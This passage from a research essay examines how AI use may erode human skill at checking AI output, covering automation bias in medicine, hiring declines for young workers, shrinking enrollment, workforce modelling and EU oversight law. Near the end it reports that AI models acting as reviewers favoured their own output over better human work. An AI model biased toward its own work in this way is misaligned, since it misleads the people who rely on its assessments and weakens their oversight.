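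Results also varied with how people used the AI. Those who mostly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. But the few who had the AI and didn't use it got 89%, which suggests that people's approach depended partly on the kind of person they were. Participants earned a flat fee of a few dollars for about 15 minutes and had no reason to care about fractions afterwards, unlike apprentices, who will soon need the skills they practice.

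*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles, which came closer to controlling how much people used it. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and those who had done more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Their results with AI also overstated how well they did without it. A manager who judges a junior employee by AI-assisted work could overestimate the employee's ability in the same way.

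*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) looks for this loss of skill among 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Two people can submit equally good AI-assisted solutions on a practice site even if only one has learned anything. Yao's evidence suggests that the qualifying rounds for major contests, which ban AI and are supervised in person, let through those who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. Exams without AI may be the simplest way for a profession to find out who can check AI's output.

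People sometimes learn from AI and keep what they learned. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* that call-center workers who had used an AI assistant kept productivity gains during outages. In a trial that *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes, almost 1,000 consultants worked on data-science tasks, and the ones with AI did better. But according to Shen and Tamkin, the consultants' new abilities did not last once they lost access.

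Tool design may also help. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that assistants that withhold answers have so far prevented losses but have not produced better results than practice without AI.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

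Experts can keep all their skills and still accept a wrong answer because they have come to expect right ones. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical experiments on it. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

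Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones did much better but still fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems make far fewer mistakes than the 12 in 40 in this study, and no patient's health depended on the answers. A lower error rate would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled, but it might also make each mistake harder to catch, because they would have more reason to trust the AI.

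An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer.

Training people to be wary may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult a chatbot's advice or ignore it. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether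 they would have done even worse.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done better by copying its answers. Doctors trusted AI too much in one trial and too little in the other, so advice to be more skeptical would have helped in the first and hurt in the second. They lacked a way to tell good advice from bad. They have the same problem with human advice. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when they believed the wrong advice came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI.

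AI can improve results in practice even though people over-rely on it in experiments. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to mammogram readings with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. As long as the AI works well, patients may be better off even if radiologists are getting worse at catching its mistakes. The loss would show mainly when the AI failed, for example on a new type of scanner.

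### Too little time, or no power to say no

Some people keep the skills to check AI's work but run out of time to do it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects programmers' comments on reviewing AI code. One wrote that the number of reviewers hasn't changed, "and neither has the human attention available". Another reported being more drained by a few hours of reading AI code than by writing code for twice as long. Reviewers often can't find out why the code does what it does, because there is no human author to ask. People who post about code review probably enjoy it less than average, but their complaints are consistent with the longer review times that Chen and Stratton measured in companies.

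Clients often pay less for checking work than for producing it because they assume checking is easier. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function from scratch. It also points out that staff engineers can develop their judgment through colleagues and employer-funded training, while freelancers have much less of either. Low rates for checking can therefore deprive freelancers of both the time to check their current work and the means to get better at checking.

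Authority is the easiest of the four to restore, because an employer can grant it quickly. But even a skilled nurse with time and the authority to override the AI can't find every kind of error. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, according to Sánchez. Nobody on a ward could have worked out those rates, because staff saw one alert at a time. Working them out required access to thousands of records and time to compare them.

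### Does judging work depend on being able to do it?

Most people who check AI's work today learned how by doing the same kind of work themselves, but they may not have needed to. A film critic can judge a film without being able to direct one. If people can learn to judge work without learning to produce it, a profession could train juniors by having them review AI output from their first day.

The Trio experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the people who had written code and struggled with it were better at finding faults. *Vibe coding* (2025), an observational study of people programming by conversation with AI, describes experienced programmers who could tell at a glance that the AI was writing from scratch something an existing library already did. They could hardly have noticed without knowing how they would have built it. The most experienced radiologists were also the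 least misled, but reading scans is itself a kind of judging, so their advantage doesn't show that people must learn to produce work before they can judge it.

Other findings suggest that experience matters less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that scientists who program check AI code in much the same ways however long they have been programming, and over half mentioned running it. But those with less than about four years' experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that developers at all levels had similar opinions of AI code, considering it useful for prototypes but often fragile. Both studies rely on what people reported, though, and a novice may run the same test as an expert, and know just as well that AI code can hide problems, but still miss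 a problem on the screen.

How much skill it takes to check AI's work probably depends on the type of error. If software marks a harmless fold in the bowel as a possible growth, a doctor can check by looking at the fold. To notice a growth it missed, she has to search the whole bowel as she would without the software. A missing "not" in a translation and a missing rule in a program are similar, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Sánchez makes a related point that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Catching errors like these seems to require most of the skill needed to do the work.

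None of these experiments tested the dependence directly. A good test would randomly assign trainees to spend several months either producing work or reviewing AI's, then ask both groups to find planted errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether people keep their skill at checking once the AI is taken away, but the experiments it reviews mostly tested how well people did tasks, and some found losses while others didn't. Until someone runs such a test, professions have to guess whether juniors can learn from reviewing AI output or still need to do work that AI could do faster.

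## Which occupations are likely to run short of people who can check AI

A profession can run short of people who can check AI's work even if none of its members gets worse at checking, because experts retire and beginners have to replace them. The risk depends partly on how the profession responded to AI.

Workers who accept AI, as most developers and doctors do, may keep their jobs but spend more time reviewing and less time doing the work themselves. When buyers take AI output instead of the worker's product, as happens to illustrators and increasingly to translators, experienced people leave and beginners struggle to start. When workers win some control over how employers use AI, as screenwriters and some nurses have, those who still have jobs keep practicing their skills, but the contract does little for people who can't get hired.

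| Profession | Practice | Supply of beginners | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Moving from writing code to reviewing it | Fewer junior hires and fewer students | Large data sets on hiring, but economists dispute the cause |
| Doctors | Little changed outside paperwork and some imaging | Medical schools and hospitals still train them | Small studies of skill, with mixed results |
| Translators | Moving from translating to post-editing, at lower pay | Few simple jobs, some reluctant supervisors | Many surveys, mostly small and self-selected |
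| Illustrators | Continues among those who refuse AI, with fewer commissions | Little known | Surveys and freelance platform data |
| Screenwriters | Continues under contract, with far fewer jobs | Junior share of television jobs steady up to 2024 | Good job counts, but little sign that AI caused the losses |
| Nurses | Continues, but software takes over some judgments | More students in health subjects | Almost nothing on skill |

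Translators seem the most likely of the six to run short of people who can catch AI errors, such as wrong advice in a medicine leaflet. Their rates leave little time for checking, many are thinking of leaving, and about half of the few potential supervisors in the Quebec survey had become reluctant to take students. Only 2.2% of the respondents had less than two years' experience, although beginners are less likely to belong to a professional order. Bowker and Rodrigues, who report that figure, also cite a fall in the number of students registering for translation degrees in Canada.

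Illustrators may leave their profession just as quickly, but a shortage of them would seldom leave a dangerous error uncaught. Doctors' errors are dangerous, but medical schools and hospital training programs largely determine how many new doctors there are, so the main risk is that doctors lose skill. The main risk for nurses is that they lack the time or authority to act on what they notice.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

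The most detailed American data on beginners come from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026, from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

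This gap arose from hiring, not from employers firing young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. A profession that trains people on the job can easily miss this problem, because the staff who can check AI's work are still employed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where users mostly worked through tasks with Claude. The researchers suggest that AI replaces written knowledge, which beginners bring from college, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, employers may be cutting the jobs in which people used to gain the knowledge AI lacks.

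These patterns are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the gap. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, was 9 percentage points, compared with about 18 before adjusting for education. That could mean graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI. But it could also mean that AI does the work degrees prepare people for, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

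Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the difference between the payroll data and the surveys is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The payroll data also exclude freelance translators and illustrators.

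### Other explanations for the gap

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, and they were responding to an earlier version of the payroll paper. They found that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They doubt that companies could have reorganized their staffing around a chatbot within months.

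They also argue that any hiring freeze makes the youngest group look worst. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. It ends the year with no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates poorly explain a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. The August data strengthen that reply, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced the estimated shortfall in the most exposed jobs only from 17.9 points to 17.8. But this evidence doesn't explain why job advertisements fell so early, so higher rates may have started a decline that AI later prolonged.

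Remote work is another possible cause. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026), a New York Fed analysis, attributes to it 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Managers find it harder to train people remotely, so they hire people who need less training. At one large company, staff who sat beside their teammates got more comments on their work, and the company preferred experienced recruits for teams spread across several locations. Most of the period studied came before capable coding agents, and adjusting for remote work in the payroll data reduced the shortfall only from 17.9 points to 15.2.

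*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs, with earlier summers. It found no jump, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one.

This is good news for graduates, but exposed professions may still have fewer beginners. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now manages a café counts as employed, but won't learn to review code at work. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the fall in young workers' employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, and less to layoffs.

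Other evidence points to several causes of young people's difficulties in the job market. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share to a general fall in job openings, and a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But total employment at French firms that use AI intensively has not diverged from employment at other firms.

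A software team that hires no juniors for five years will lack people with five years' experience, whatever caused the hiring freeze. If interest rates were the cause, hiring should recover, and if closed offices were, they can reopen. But if employers stopped hiring beginners because AI does their work, they have no reason to start again.

### Fewer computing students and discouraged mathematicians

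Students seem to have noticed the weak job market. Preliminary figures for fall 2026 in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) show enrollment in computer and information science down 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6%, and enrollment in health subjects grew 6.2% at four-year colleges.

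Computer science enrollment had already fallen in fall 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* reported losses of between 3.6% and 14.0%, depending on the type of institution and degree. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14%, according to Bensen's *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (2026). Most of those graduates probably chose their subject around 2024, so the larger recent falls in enrollment have yet to affect the number of graduates.

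AI is only part of the explanation here too. A Clearinghouse researcher told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that an earlier decline reflected fewer international students as well as the rise of AI. Computing enrollment had also grown very high before it fell. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate computer science enrollment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% to 555 in 2025, which is still nearly twice the 2015 figure, according to MarketWatch (2026). The drop is steeper at Carleton College in Minnesota, where 73 seniors and 34 juniors are majoring in the subject.

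AI can discourage people who are already well into their training, as it has in mathematics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they might be gloomier now. However, the more worried may have been more likely to reply, and people who think they are less likely to stay may still do so. If many do leave, mathematics could be short of people to referee papers in 2035.

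### Why a shortage appears years later

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how long a profession can stop training people before anyone notices. Suppose there are 10,000 experts, 4% of them retire or leave each year, and training takes five years. To keep the profession the same size, employers take on 400 trainees a year, all of whom are assumed to qualify. The number of experts each year is 96% of the previous year's number, plus the trainees who have just finished.

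Now employers change their hiring. In the last column, working conditions also get worse, and 7% of experts leave each year instead of 4%.

| Years after the change | Half as many trainees | No trainees | Half as many trainees, and 7% of experts leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |
| 10 | 9,100 | 8,200 | 6,900 |
| 15 | 8,300 | 6,600 | 5,700 |
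| 20 | 7,700 | 5,400 | 4,800 |

If employers stop taking trainees, the number of experts stays at 10,000 for five years, because people hired earlier are still qualifying. During those years employers save the trainees' salaries and lose nothing. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a professor who wrote in *Science* that he was considering AI instead of a graduate assistant, because students' value "emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns". An employer can also hope to recruit experts trained elsewhere, but this works only while other employers keep training them.

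Rebuilding the workforce would take even longer. If employers went back to taking on 400 trainees a year after ten years without any, the number of experts would keep falling until year 15, the last year without new graduates, when it would reach about 6,600. It would not return to 9,000 until year 45.

Translators look more likely than developers to run short of people who can check AI, because they may be losing veterans as well as beginners, while developers are mostly losing beginners. Higher departures reduce the supply of checkers immediately, whereas reduced hiring takes longer to have an effect.

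In the same example, a permanent 19% cut in trainees, the size of the shortfall in the payroll data, would leave about 9,100 experts after 20 years. That is a modest loss, so the current gap would become serious only if it kept widening. A shortage also depends on how many experts a profession needs. If better AI let 7,000 people do all the checking, halving the number of trainees would cause no shortage within 20 years. But if AI triples the amount of code or text that needs checking, even 10,000 may be too few.

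The headcounts in the table are based on every trainee becoming an expert. But juniors could spend their five years approving AI output without learning to find its faults, as the weakest groups in the coding and math experiments did on short tasks. If that happens, the profession could have 10,000 members but far fewer who can check AI output.

### Whether acceptance does the most damage

The professions happiest with AI may be the first to lose the ability to check it, because they hand over the most practice and nobody protects that practice. Evidence from developers gives this some support. In the Stack Overflow poll of April 2026, 47% of respondents strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57% a year earlier. Some of that confidence is justified, because agents have improved. But reviewers who expect fewer errors tend to look less hard for them, and few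 developers have a union that would object if their employers stopped hiring juniors.

Whether a profession runs short of people who can check AI seems to depend less on what it thinks of AI than on which tasks AI takes and whether somebody pays for beginners to learn. Many translators dislike post-editing, yet it has taken over much of their practice, and their rates are too low for them to do it carefully. Doctors are far more positive about AI and have lost much less of their practice, because the tools they use most write notes and summarize research.

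Refusing to use AI protects skill, but mostly the refuser's own. An illustrator who never uses an image generator will draw as well in ten years as she does now, if she can still earn a living. Godot's restrictions on AI code are also meant to help newcomers learn from reviewers' comments. Screenwriters' contract protections keep people writing, though fewer than in 2022.

Researchers have not compared how well members of different professions catch AI errors, so this ranking relies on indirect evidence about hiring, pay and time.

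### Proofs, tests and AI reviewers

A shortage of checkers would matter less if machines could do the checking. Software is the most promising case. A formal proof shows mathematically that code has a certain property for every allowed input, while tests try only some inputs. A simple and reliable program can check the proof line by line. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs it had found in some of them.

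Reviewers don't need to read these proofs to know that they are right, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users want. Similarly, a proof that a shipping calculator never crashes would not reveal that it charges islanders the wrong price. Proofs reduce routine checking but leave the developer with questions about purpose, which often take the most experience to answer.

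Mathematics has automated the most checking, since a computer can verify a whole formal proof. People still need to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, and to understand why it is true. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expects that results could arrive faster than people can review and process them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He thinks mathematicians would then decide which results matter and how to present them. That work requires people who know the subject, but 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed thought their chances of staying in the field had fallen.

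Translators can expect less help from proofs, because nobody can formally define a good translation, a sensible discharge plan or a funny scene. The remaining option for such work is to have one AI check another, which is already useful for catching obvious mistakes, such as a missing paragraph or the wrong dose in a leaflet.

AI reviewers can be biased toward their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let such a model choose between a junior's report and an AI's might conclude that it no longer needed juniors. Epoch could detect the bias because its staff knew how to do the tasks.

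Reviewers from a different AI company might be less biased, and models will improve. The delay in the illustrative example supports this argument, since AI will be much better than today's by the time a shortage begins in the 2030s. Employers who stop training people now are betting on that improvement. If they are wrong, rebuilding the profession will take decades, whereas an employer who trains too many people loses only some salaries. This is a good reason to keep training more people than current demand seems to justify, at least where errors are dangerous.

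### What oversight laws assume

Legislators have begun to require human checkers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

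These duties cover, for example, AI used in hiring, emergency triage and many medical devices. They don't generally cover AI translations of novels or advertisements. The Montefiore nurses' right to override AI resembles one part of Article 14, but the nurses had to bargain for it because American hospitals have no such general duty.

The Act assumes that competent people are available to hire. It sets no minimum time for checking a decision and does not require overseers to keep doing the work without AI. A hospital that can't find enough skilled overseers could stop using the system, pay more to attract them, or appoint someone who approves everything. The last option is the cheapest, and it is hard for an inspector to spot because a doctor who checks a correct recommendation and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who never looked.

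The duty may also help to prevent a shortage, because employers who must have competent overseers have a reason to train them, much as the need for a licensed doctor's signature keeps doctors in demand. The effect depends on when the duty applies. The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

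### Remedies

Protected practice means setting aside time to work without AI, as airline pilots do in simulators. It is harder to justify with real patients. Going by the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists might miss one or two more cancers for every 1,000 women they screen on AI-free days. Hospitals could avoid this by having radiologists practice on old scans whose results the hospital already knows. They could also have radiologists record their own opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion, although this would use up some of the time AI saves. There is not yet solid evidence that either method preserves skills.

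Paid placements can bring beginners into the profession. Bowker and Rodrigues recommend that Quebec translators use Young Canada Works in Both Official Languages, a government program that helps employers hire people aged 18 to 30 for 6 to 16 weeks. It pays up to half of the cost for qualifying companies and public bodies, and up to 70% for nonprofits. This could persuade an agency to take a student whose work is still worse than a machine's. But a summer subsidy doesn't create a first permanent job, which may be harder to get than a placement now that AI translates the simple texts.

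Universities can replace some placements with simulated translation bureaus, where students manage projects, translate, revise and post-edit. These suit a profession with few willing supervisors, but they take a lot of teaching time, which Bowker and Rodrigues think small Canadian programs might struggle to provide.

Staffing minimums oblige employers to keep people they might prefer to do without. California allows at most five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards, so a hospital can't use a low score for how sick its patients are to justify having fewer nurses than the law requires. Screenwriters' contracts set a minimum size for many television writers' rooms. Both rules protect the time and practice of people at work, but neither requires an employer to hire a beginner. A showrunner who must employ five writers can choose five veterans. Reserving one of those places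 for a newcomer would do more for the supply of future experts, but a union whose current members are short of work might find it hard to ask for that.
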